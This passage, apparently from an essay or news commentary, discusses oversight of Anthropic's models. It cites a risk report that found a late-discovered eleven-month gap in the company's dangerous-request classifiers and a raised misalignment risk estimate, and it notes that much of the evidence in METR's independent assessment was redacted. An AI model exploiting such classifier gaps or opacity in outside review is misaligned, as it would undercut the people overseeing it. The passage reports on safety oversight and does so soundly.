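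Anthropic may have missed other signs too, and neither fear nor conviction can make a company hold back a model over a problem it hasn't noticed. A blogger points out in a reading of the August document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that the company was late to discover an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

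Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy, and METR now sees much more of Anthropic's work than it did for the October review. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a responsible reason in a race, but the removal leaves customers, investors and most officials unable to judge for themselves how close the models are to being dangerous.
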